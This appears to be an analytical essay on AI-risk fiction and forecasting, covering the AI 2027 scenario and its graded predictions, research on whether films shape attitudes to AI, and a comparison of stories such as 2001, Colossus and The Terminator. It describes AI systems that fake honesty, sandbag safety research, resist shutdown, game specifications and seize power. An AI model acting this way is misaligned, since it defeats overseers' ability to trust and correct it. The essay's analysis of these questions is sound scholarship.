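| September 2027 | 50 |

At a fifty-fold speed-up, OpenBrain does a year of research in about a week. By then, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are working at 50 times human speed, but the overall speed-up is only fifty-fold because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Working out a story in this much detail forces writers to deal with such bottlenecks, which are easy to overlook when people speak only of an "intelligence explosion".

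Agent-4 also illustrates the alignment problem much better than the Terminator does. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where it could check for it, so Agent-4 learned to look honest. It wants to succeed, gain influence and stay switched on, and it cares about humans roughly as much as most humans care about insects. OpenBrain catches it because it gets better at some safety research when there is noise in its workings, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the press.

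The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The AIs pretend to serve people until they no longer need them, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of officials and executives. The team wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome. But *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo, sums up the race ending as human extinction and the slowdown ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

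According to the same write-up, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president. The write-up gives no source for the figure, and nobody knows how many of those readers reached either ending. In September 2026, Perfil's *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* retold the scenario for Argentine readers after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at the race to build superintelligence.

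### How well *AI 2027* has predicted events

The authors check their scenario by estimating how fast the real world is moving compared with the story. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027, from about 21 to 32 months after the story's publication in April 2025. If reality moves at 65% of that pace, the process should start about 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027.

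| Real pace compared with the story | AI starts taking over AI research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, estimated that progress on the predictions with numbers was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. It moved the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power to slow. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. The story clearly overstated OpenBrain's lead, putting its competitors three to nine months behind, while the real American companies were within about two months of one another.

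By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The authors were pleased with their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", and much less pleased with the next one, "China Wakes Up". In that chapter the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI projects, but as far as they could tell this had not happened. They had also expected OpenBrain's security to hold off organised criminals by this point, but they judged that OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of that standard because neither was secure against current AI agents.

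Their biggest miss was public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey they had chosen to track it showed no progress. They suspect they picked a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. But the result counts somewhat against the view that a widely read scenario must have made the public pay attention.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Counting only the part METR attributed to AI gave a speed-up of about 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the story. Everyone on the team now thought that an AI able to replace every human AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance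 of arriving before 2029.

The earlier grades averaged many predictions, while November's "five months ahead" measures only how much AI is speeding up AI research and comes from a single company. METR's range was also wide. At the low end, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2 times and the lead would probably disappear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that progress is accelerating but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and that they needed METR's report to believe what the companies had already told them.

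Ramez Naam, himself a science fiction novelist, thinks the *AI 2027* scenario is badly off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research is messier than the tests that forecasters rely on, and the tasks that AI completes in it are much shorter than the story implies. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems finished 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than it does in the story, so by his measure the gap is widening.

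These results may not contradict each other. METR's report was about Anthropic, while Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. An AI could also speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks while people still plan the long ones. If so, the story may be right about the speed of progress but wrong about how little the human researchers have left to do.

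The grades also leave out the claim that frightens readers most, that Agent-4 secretly turns against its makers. The authors could quantify revenue, computing power and test scores, but a reader who commented on the early 2026 grading pointed out that nobody can score a statement such as "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Some of the successes were also easy. For example, the authors acknowledge that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

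### False precision, advocacy and missing futures

A story has to happen on particular dates, and critics can fairly ask how anybody could know that a superhuman programmer will arrive in March 2027. *AI 2027* argues that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that concrete ones let people check years later who was right. It also says that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the story. This is a good reply for readers who look for it, but the title gives only one year, so other readers may miss the uncertainty.

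The authors thought that year was the most likely one, which is different from the year by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event has a 15% chance of happening in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, yet there is a 63% chance that the event comes after 2029 or never. The team's forecasts had a similar gap. Its statistical model gave December 2028 for the superhuman programmer, and Eli Lifland, one of the authors, put the even-chance date at 2030. In November 2025 the team added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings about this, evidently because they thought readers were getting it wrong. Perfil's headline was about the day AI kills us all, but its article did explain that the authors had not fixed a date for the end of humanity.

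Some critics suspect that the forecast is advocacy. The forecasters deny that it recommends anything and say they aimed only at accuracy. They do have strong views on policy, and one of them, Thomas Larsen, had founded an organisation that advises policy makers on AI. Their November update presented the new forecast alongside an urgent call to pause or slow the most advanced AI. The forecast may still be right, but their policy views are a reason to give more weight to the predictions that outsiders can check.

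A vivid scenario can also make readers overlook other possibilities. The team wrote two endings and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which helps. But AI becomes superintelligent within a few years in both endings, so neither shows what might happen if progress stalls. Other critics think the second ending is too optimistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the website of MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, praises the scenario but calls only the race ending realistic, and complains of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. Presenting two endings together can make them look equally likely, even when a critic or an author doesn't think they are.

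### Hopeful stories

People who write about AI going well have also won prizes. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, collected scholars' opinions on which AI stories were missing. They describe the dominant stories as split between threat and "myopic solutionism", roughly the belief that technology will fix everything. They also point out that most of these stories come from technology companies, the media and science fiction authors, who have their own motives and belong to particular groups. Hudson and colleagues tried to widen the range of ideas by interviewing technologists and science fiction writers and holding a workshop with experts.

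The Future of Life Institute, which had complained for years about Terminator pictures, ran a worldbuilding contest in 2022. Entrants had to describe a plausible 2045 in which AI as capable as humans had existed for at least five years, there had been no major war or catastrophe, and the future looked bright. They supplied a year-by-year timeline and short stories about ordinary days. The timeline was a clever requirement, because it is harder to explain how the world could get from 2022 to a pleasant 2045 than to describe one. The institute and a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters also backed a contest for television scripts set in hopeful futures. Neither contest seems to have produced a widely watched film or series.

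In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down and to check on each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade rather than a single year.

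The story format forced the authors to work out what would happen if one side broke the deal. By then both countries would own far more computing power than when they signed, so a new race would be faster than the old one. Their answer is that each side must be able to destroy the other's newer machines. America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, so that either could wreck the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war. This may be unworkable, but a general call for international cooperation would not have exposed the problem.

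The future in *AI 2040* is still a strange one to hope for. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and most people live on a share of what the machines produce. *AI 2040* gives something like its plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. Few hopeful stories include odds, and these probably keep readers from assuming that the plan will succeed.

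A large readership doesn't show that readers learned anything, and people who finish a long scenario about AI were probably interested in AI already. Researchers could test this fairly by giving some people *AI 2027*, others a plain summary of the same claims, and others something unrelated. A month later, they could ask all the participants why Agent-4 deceived its makers, how likely they think such deception is, and what other futures they can describe. If the story readers explained the deception best but could imagine only two futures, the result would partly support both sides of the argument about fiction. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

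## The case that fiction changes few minds, and the surveys and experiments that test it

Some scholars doubt that stories about AI change what many people believe. Adults are practiced at telling films from news, and most people who enjoyed *Jurassic Park* did not start worrying about dinosaurs. The media scholar Jenny Kitzinger, who found that audiences could make this distinction in her research on biotechnology, objects to what she calls the "sci-fi alibi", the habit of dismissing public concern about a technology by blaming films for it. This habit lets officials avoid responding to people's concerns.

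People may worry about AI for reasons other than fiction, such as losing work to it or reading about it in a newspaper. In a survey of 1,000 American adults about the 2024 presidential election, four in five were at least somewhat worried about AI's role in spreading misinformation. People who followed the news, particularly on television, tended to worry more, but worry had no clear link to whether people had used tools such as ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that the news worried them, since worried people may watch more of it, but it makes the news another plausible source of the worry besides films. Even someone who mentions Skynet may just be using a familiar name for a fear that came from elsewhere.

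Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, suspects that films matter more than this. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him wondering how the debate about these weapons would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films, and whether people would fear the weapons at all. Researchers can't answer his questions directly, because they can't observe a United States without the films, so they have had to look for indirect evidence.

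### Two theories of how stories persuade

Kitzinger's critics can appeal to cultivation and narrative transportation, the two theories behind the survey on mind uploading. Cultivation, the slow effect of repeated viewing, began as a theory about television. Someone who watches crime dramas every night for twenty years may come to think burglary is more common than it is, without believing any particular episode. If cultivation also shapes views of AI, people who watch a lot of science fiction should hold different views from people who watch little, and one more film should have little effect on either group.

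The theory also predicts that viewers' opinions should drift towards whatever the stories usually show. This is hard to apply to AI, because stories portray it in conflicting ways. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, list menacing machines such as HAL 9000, Skynet and Ultron, but also helpful ones such as Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films. They knew of no systematic count showing which kind predominates. If heavy viewers turn out to have ordinary opinions about AI, the films may have had no effect, or the effects of the helpful and menacing portrayals may have cancelled out.

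Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, could work much faster. A reader anxious to know whether Langdon will escape isn't thinking of objections, and so may accept a claim they would have resisted in an essay. On this theory, a single story can change beliefs, and it should do so more in absorbed readers than in bored ones.

Science fiction may be less persuasive than other fiction because its settings are less familiar. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which the psychologist David Rapp and others put information into stories and then quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used the information less when the story was fantastical than when its setting was familiar, though they still used some of it. By this standard, *Origin* should persuade more people than a film about soldiers fighting robots in 2029, because Winston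 works in a real museum in present-day Spain.

### Reminding people of killer robots

Sceptics about fiction's influence are most likely to cite Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's survey on autonomous weapons. The two political scientists write in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

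Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. When people explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. In a blog post about polling on the subject, Carpenter reported that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for a ban campaign either, although it seemed to affect press coverage. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

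A survey of this size could easily miss a modest effect. If each group has 500 people and about half of them oppose the weapons, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. To be detected four times out of five, a real difference would have to be about 2.8 times that, or roughly 9 points. The survey would probably have missed a 4-point shift caused by the reminder, though a shift of that size would matter in a close vote.

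The reminder is also a weak test of the films' effect. Most people in both halves had presumably known about the Terminator for years. If the films had made them all more afraid, both halves would have been equally afraid and the comparison would have missed the effect. Young and Carpenter therefore have better evidence about what campaigners gain by mentioning films than about how the films themselves changed people's views.

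Science fiction fans did react to the order of the questions. People who had seen a great many of the films opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and their opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first. The order was random, so this extra opposition can't be explained by the kind of people who become fans. But these fans were a small part of the sample, and small groups produce striking results by chance more often than large ones. I would want to see the result repeated in a survey of fans alone before relying on it.

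Pictures of fictional machines also seem to have little effect by themselves. In an experiment within a national survey, Brewer, Wilson and two colleagues showed people virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films or no picture. They paired the pictures with text that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box, a source of dangers that nobody can put back. The pictures alone did not change support for AI, while the text did. Support was lowest when people saw a menacing film AI beside the Pandora's box text, and highest when a friendly machine accompanied the text about progress. A picture of the Terminator may therefore make an alarming newspaper article more alarming, even if it has no effect above a cheerful one. The experiment did not test cultivation or transportation, because a still picture has no plot.

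### The same people, six months apart

Brewer and colleagues then studied viewing habits, surveying 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and interviewing 1,205 of them again that autumn. People rated their support for AI from 0 to 4 in answer to questions about developing, funding and banning it. They also reported how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology.

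The first question in the March survey was what came to mind first when people thought of AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers, but only 35 people (under 2%) mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. Far more people wrote something like "robots" or "computers". Another 13% described AI as a Pandora's box and 9% as progress. People who watched science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. Those who mentioned a film or series supported AI about as much as everyone else.

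The news doesn't fully explain these fears either. Brewer and colleagues checked 114 news stories from that period and found the theme of progress in 55% and Pandora's box in 33%, roughly the reverse of the public's emphasis. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention both themes, and overall they became somewhat more favourable to AI by the autumn.

Science fiction viewing did not predict any overall change in support. The estimate was 0.02 points for each step on the viewing scale, with a standard error of 0.03. Over the three steps from hardly ever watching to watching nearly every day, that is a change of between about −0.12 and +0.24 points on the five-point scale. This null result is much more informative than Young and Carpenter's because it rules out a large effect of ordinary viewing over those six months.

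Viewing did seem to matter when combined with other habits. The table shows the level of support the researchers' model predicted for the autumn.

| Other habit | Support among people who hardly ever watch science fiction | Support among people who watch it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follow it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Hardly ever talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
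| Talk about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news became more supportive of AI, while fans who talked about technology with friends turned against it. The researchers suggest that favourable news led fans to discount the menacing machines in films, while conversations kept returning to those machines because they make better stories. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody recorded which films these people had watched or what they said to their friends. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support. That is too little to build a theory on, but the pattern suggests that an average effect of zero can hide groups moving in opposite directions.

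This study has a more serious weakness as evidence against cultivation. To measure change, the researchers adjusted for what people already thought in March. If someone had been watching frightening films since 1984, any effect of those films would already have been present in their March answers, and the adjustment would have removed it. The autumn results show only what another six months of viewing did to people who had mostly been watching for years. Our only evidence about the effect of those earlier years is the March comparison between heavy and light viewers, which also found no significant link but has a different problem.

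### Tastes and effects

People choose what they watch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people in a town of 1,000 love technology. Of these, 60% watch a lot of science fiction and 80% support AI. Among the other 700, only 20% watch a lot of it and 40% support AI. Suppose also that the films have no effect on anybody.

Of the 320 heavy viewers, 180 would be technology lovers, and 200 (62.5%) would support AI. Of the 680 light viewers, 120 would be technology lovers, and 320 (about 47%) would support AI. A researcher might credit this 15-point gap to the films, although it came entirely from taste.

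Now suppose that heavy viewing does have an effect and lowers anyone's chance of supporting AI by 15 points.

| What heavy viewing really does | Support among heavy viewers | Support among light viewers | Gap the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 47.1% | About 15 points |
| Lowers support by 15 points | 47.5% | 47.1% | Almost none |

In the second case, the films have reduced support for AI, but the survey finds no correlation. Taste can produce a correlation when films have no effect, or hide the effect when they do, so a correlation of zero is no more trustworthy than a positive one. This applies both to the survey on mind uploading, in which frequent viewers were more supportive, and to the March 2020 survey, in which they were not.

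Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, education, politics, how much people relied on technology and how far they deferred to scientists. But two engineers who match on all of these can still feel differently about machines, and the one who likes them more will probably own more science fiction.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) has a related problem. The researchers held focus groups and ran an online survey to find out whether entertainment strongly influences how Americans see AI. According to *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), the survey drew 1,222 responses and found a significant relationship between people's beliefs about AI in entertainment and their beliefs about AI in reality.

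We would expect this if films shape beliefs, but also if beliefs shape how people see films. Someone who already thinks real AI is close to human intelligence will probably find *Ex Machina* more realistic than someone who thinks AI is glorified autocomplete. The same pattern may also appear if some people give high ratings to everything. The survey is also old for this subject. The data file that Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021) deposited is dated April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. At that time most people had few chances to compare a fictional AI with one they could talk to.

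### Asking people what influenced them

In *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) directly asked 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India whether science fiction films had significantly influenced their views on AI, and 67.5% agreed. The researchers concluded that such films play a significant role in shaping public understanding.

The students' other answers cast doubt on the 67.5% figure. Only 49% watched science fiction films three or more times a year, and 13.9% never watched them. Even if all the regular viewers agreed with the statement, at least 18.5% of the whole group (67.5 − 49) must have claimed a significant influence from films they rarely or never watched. Some may have been thinking of a film that impressed them as children. Others probably agreed because the statement sounded reasonable.

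A deeper problem is that the question asks people to compare their opinions with the ones they would hold if they had never seen the films, and nobody knows what those would be. A student who thinks AI will help scientists, and who remembers a film in which it did, may credit the film even if a lecture persuaded her. The students also don't seem to have learned the lesson that critics of Hollywood expect films to teach. On a scale of concern from 1 to 5, they rated AI escaping human control 2.82 on average, slightly below the midpoint, and ethical misuse 3.57. Negi and colleagues don't report a comparison between the opinions of heavy and light viewers, which would also have been weak evidence, but stronger than the students' own judgments of how films influenced them.

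Santos and colleagues got an even higher figure in their survey, where 113 of 121 people said science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly. They recruited first on Reddit forums about science fiction and AI, then among their own friends and colleagues, and about a third of respondents had doctorates. Someone who answers a survey because it is about science fiction is quite likely to think science fiction is important. The researchers acknowledge that their recruiting may have introduced bias, and they describe the influence as modest.

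Self-reports are equally weak evidence when they support Kitzinger's side. Young and Carpenter were somewhat reassured that few people gave science fiction as a reason for fearing autonomous weapons. But people seldom know where they got an idea, and it is embarrassing to tell a researcher that yours came from a film. If films do work through cultivation, viewers are unlikely to notice the effect.

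### Showing people a whole film

Experiments avoid the problem of taste because the researcher decides who watches what. Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to one of two full-length films. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), has no robots and follows journalists investigating a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions about care robots straight afterwards and again about two weeks later.

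Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* rated their idea of what such robots could do a full point clearer on a five-point scale than the other group did, and the difference was still 0.97 points after two weeks. Their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher, with a standard error of 0.25, and 0.12 points higher at the second survey, and neither difference was significant. With so few students, the true effect on willingness could have been anything from a moderate fall to a fairly large rise.

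Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased willingness indirectly. Students who saw it had a concept of robots that was 1.00 point clearer. Each point of clarity went with a 0.38-point stronger feeling that robots suited them, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30. But the total effect was only 0.16, and 0.03 of it came directly from the film, so the other indirect effects must have added up to about −0.17. The researchers suggest that understanding a new machine better may also put some people off it.

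Only the first step in this chain was experimental, because the researchers decided who saw the film but not who came away with a clear idea of robots or who felt that robots suited them. A student who already liked gadgets may have given high ratings on all three sets of questions. I think we can safely conclude that the film taught students what a care robot might be for, but nobody knows whether it made them want one.

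That is still a real effect, and it lasted longer than many people would guess. It supports the view that stories help people picture an unfamiliar technology, but it gives little support to the theory of transportation, because how absorbed a student felt made no difference to the results. The two groups were about equally absorbed in their films, at 5.2 out of 7.

*Robot & Frank* is a gentle comedy about a robot that helps people, so we have to turn to research on other subjects to see what a frightening film would do. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 272 adults and about 700 students. Some people read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government forces children to kill each other, and watched scenes from the film. Everyone then rated various ways of resisting an unjust government from 0 (never justifiable)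 to 100 (always justifiable). The table shows the average ratings for armed rebellion.

| Experiment | What the comparison group saw | Comparison group's rating | Rating after *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 13 | 22 |
| 2 | Nothing | 22 | 31 |
| 3 | Nothing | 24 | 29 |
| 3 | News of real protests in Thailand | 23 | 29 |

In the first experiment, the novel and film *Divergent* produced a similar rise. To test whether any violent film would do the same, Jones and Paris showed another group scenes from *The Fast and the Furious* in the second experiment. According to their summary for Good Authority, that group did not become significantly more willing to justify violence. News of the Thai protests, with tear gas and bloody injuries, also had little effect.

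These results suggest that a story can influence people even when they know it is fiction. Everybody in the experiments knew that Panem, the country in *The Hunger Games*, does not exist, but many of them still changed their answers. It seems to have been enough that the story made rebellion look brave and necessary.

The effect is smaller than it sounds, however. The rises that Jones and Paris describe as seven to eight percentage points are movements along the slider, not the share of people who changed sides, and the average person still ended up much closer to "never" than to "always". In the third experiment, the increases over people who had seen nothing were about 5 points for both armed rebellion and violent protest. Neither was significant, even with one-tailed tests, which look only for changes in the expected direction and so make significance easier to reach. The researchers also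 questioned people straight after the clips, so any effect could have worn off within hours.

The stories changed some opinions but not others. Approval of civil disobedience hardly changed, perhaps because it was already high. Jones and Paris also found no sign that the stories reduced trust in politicians, although many critics think dark fiction makes people cynical. A thriller about AI could therefore change what readers are willing to permit (such as shutting down a data centre by force) without changing how likely they think a catastrophe is. A survey that asked only for forecasts would not detect this change in what readers would permit.

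### One viewing and forty years of films

An experiment that shows people one film can't measure the effect that decades of films have had on them. The comparison group in an AI experiment has grown up with the same films, jokes and newspaper pictures as everybody else, and researchers can't undo that exposure. Similarly, giving one more cigarette to half of a group of lifelong smokers and checking them the next morning wouldn't show whether the previous forty years of smoking had harmed them.

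Comparing heavy with light viewers doesn't fully solve this either. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* still knows roughly what happens in it, because other people often mention it. If the films made a whole country slightly more wary of machines, people who watched them and people who only heard about them might now be equally wary, and surveys within the country would not detect the effect.

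Previous exposure doesn't always prevent a story from having an effect, though. Jones and Paris asked people whether they had already encountered *The Hunger Games*, and those who had were at least as affected by the new exposure as those who hadn't. The difference between the groups was not significant, so this is only a hint. If the same is true of AI films, experiments can still detect an effect in people who have seen many of them.

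Experiments based on a single viewing can also overstate a film's effect. Participants watch one story without distractions and immediately answer questions about its subject. Outside the laboratory, someone who sees the film on Friday might watch a comedy on Saturday and a news report about hospital scans on Monday. The laboratory result may therefore be close to the largest effect one film can have. Researchers should be especially careful about multiplying it by the number of films a person has seen, since a tenth film about a killer robot adds much less than the first.

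### How a trial could test *Origin*

None of these studies used *Origin* or any other novel about superintelligence. Most tested films, clips or reminders of films, and all but two collected their answers before ChatGPT existed. The studies that found the least influence measured general support for AI or for weapons, not whether people understand how a helpful machine could become dangerous, which is what a reader might learn from Winston.

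A good trial would recruit adults who have not read *Origin* and don't know how it ends, and would assign them at random to four groups. One would read the novel. Another would read a Brown thriller with no AI in it, such as *The Da Vinci Code*, to account for the effects of reading any Brown thriller. A third would read an edited *Origin*, which would need Brown's permission, in which a human assistant arranges the murders and Winston is innocent. The fourth would read a two-page article explaining in plain words how an AI that had to attract the largest possible audience might arrange a killing.

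If readers of *Origin* ended up with the same opinions as readers of *The Da Vinci Code*, Kitzinger's view would look right for this novel. If readers of the real *Origin* and the edited one differed, the difference would have to come from Winston's guilt, since nearly everything else would be the same. And if people who read the article understood the danger as well as people who read the novel, and remembered it as long, there would be little reason to prefer a 400-page novel to a two-page article. Appel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that gives some reason to expect the story to have an extra effect. People found a robot less eerie after reading a short story about it than after reading a leaflet.

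The researchers should ask everyone the same questions a month before the reading, a week after it and again six months later. They should mix the questions about AI with others on religion, Spain and hospital waiting times, so that readers don't guess the study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. They should ask how likely an AI disaster is, and also ask people to explain in their own words how a well-behaved AI might come to hurt someone. Graders who don't know who read what could then sort the explanations into those that blame malice and those that blame the AI's goal. The researchers could also give each person ten dollars to divide between several charities, including one that works on AI safety, because people can say they are worried without being willing to give anything up.

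The trial would need to be much larger than the one with *Robot & Frank*. Suppose that people's estimates of the risk, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that a difference of 5 points would be worth detecting. For a four-in-five chance of detecting it, the usual formula gives about 15.7 × (25 ÷ 5)², or 392, people in each group. Four groups would need nearly 1,600 people who answer the final survey. To detect a difference of 3 points, each group would need almost 1,100. With 28 people in each group, as Appel and colleagues had, the difference would have to be about 19 points for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

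Many people assigned to read *Origin* would give up partway through, and they would probably differ from those who finished. If the researchers dropped them, the remaining readers would be those who enjoy thrillers about technology, and differences in taste would again distort the results. The researchers would have to keep surveying the people who gave up and count them with the group they were assigned to, even those who read only the first chapter.

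## What other well-known AI stories get right and wrong

Most people know fictional AI from stories other than Brown's, and some of those stories are much better guides to AI risk than others. The table compares seven of the best known, counting the two *Mission: Impossible* films about an AI called the Entity as one story.

| Story | What the AI wants | Why it turns harmful | How it gains power | Who could have stopped it | How it ends |
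|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Runaround" (1942) | To obey orders and avoid damage | A casual order conflicts with its self-protection | It gains none | The engineer who gave the order | An engineer risks his life and the robot rescues him |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | To complete a secret mission | The crew plan to disconnect it | It already runs the ship | The planners who made it keep the secret | The last astronaut disconnects it |
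| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | To prevent war | It decides that people are the obstacle to peace | Nuclear blackmail, with a Soviet partner | The government, before switching it on | It rules the world |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | To survive | It judges all humans to be a threat | The military put it in charge of its weapons | The military | The heroine destroys one robot, but the war is still to come |
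| *Her* (2013) | Company, then growth | It outgrows the people who love it | It improves its own software | The company that sells it | The AIs all leave |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | To get out | Its maker holds it captive and plans to overwrite it | It charms a visiting programmer | Its maker | It kills its maker, traps the programmer and escapes |
| *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | Nuclear weapons and its own survival | The films barely explain | False information, human followers and hacked networks | Governments that wanted to own it | The heroes trap it in a storage device |

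Several of these AIs attack when people try to restrict them or switch them off. HAL reads the astronauts' lips as they discuss disconnecting it, and Colossus launches a missile after its makers cut its link to the Soviet computer. Such behavior is a reasonable guess about instrumental goals, although the shutdown experiments suggest that real models resist mainly to finish a task.

### Badly given instructions

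"Runaround" is the oldest of the seven stories, but its problem is the most modern. Two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their base from the sun, so one of them sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find it running in circles around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

Asimov's robots follow Three Laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second makes it obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third makes it protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

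As written, the laws are ranked, so Speedy should go straight to the pool, whatever the danger. In the story, they act more like forces of different strengths. The engineer gave his order casually, so the Second Law's pull is weak. The Third Law's pull is strong because the manufacturer reinforced it in this expensive model and there is a chemical hazard near the pool.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 40, while the danger pushes it back with a strength of 100 − 10*d*, where *d* is its distance from the pool in kilometres. The two are equal at 6 kilometres. Speedy advances when it is further out, where the order is stronger, and retreats when it is closer, where the danger is stronger, so it keeps circling at 6 kilometres. An urgent order with a strength above 100 would have taken it to the pool. One of the engineers walks out into the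 lethal heat so that the First Law overrides everything else and Speedy comes to save him.

No one in Asimov's "Runaround" is malicious, and a human assistant would have understood the order, so the story accurately depicts how instructions fail. Asimov's idea that a strong enough competing pressure can override a safety rule also fits trained models fairly well, though nobody can build such laws into a language model the way he built them into Speedy.

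HAL's instructions are worse than Speedy's. HAL must help the crew while hiding the purpose of their mission from the two astronauts who are awake. The film *2001* only hints that this conflict causes the murders, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name and the 1984 film sequel, *2010*, make this explicit. A viewer who has seen only *2001* could easily conclude that HAL went mad or wanted to live.

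Colossus follows a clear instruction to prevent nuclear war. Its makers give it sole control of America's missiles and seal it inside a mountain where nobody can tamper with it. It then prevents war by threatening to destroy any city that disobeys. This is specification gaming on a global scale. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) groups Colossus with VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot*, and with the robots of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), which also imprison people to protect them. The sealed mountain is a good detail too, because it keeps out Colossus's owners as well as their enemies.

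### Awakening and hatred

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* treats *The Terminator* as the model for most screen stories of AI failure, in which an enormous AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. The paper gives no count to support "most", but the plot is familiar.

"Becoming self-aware" combines several changes that need not happen together. An AI could become conscious without becoming more intelligent, or become much more intelligent without changing its goals. Films need a single moment when the machine wakes up to give the audience a before and an after. According to Eden, careful accounts of superintelligence reject the idea that human traits could suddenly appear in a machine. The experiments in which models cheated and blackmailed don't support that idea either. The models behaved badly while doing assigned tasks, and the researchers did not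 need to assume that any model had woken up.

Skynet, the computer behind the war in *The Terminator*, is also less hateful than people remember. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) describes its motive in the same way. In the 1991 sequel, its operators panic and try to shut it down before it strikes. Skynet's motive is therefore defensible, but the film's imagery of a grinning metal skeleton makes that easy to miss.

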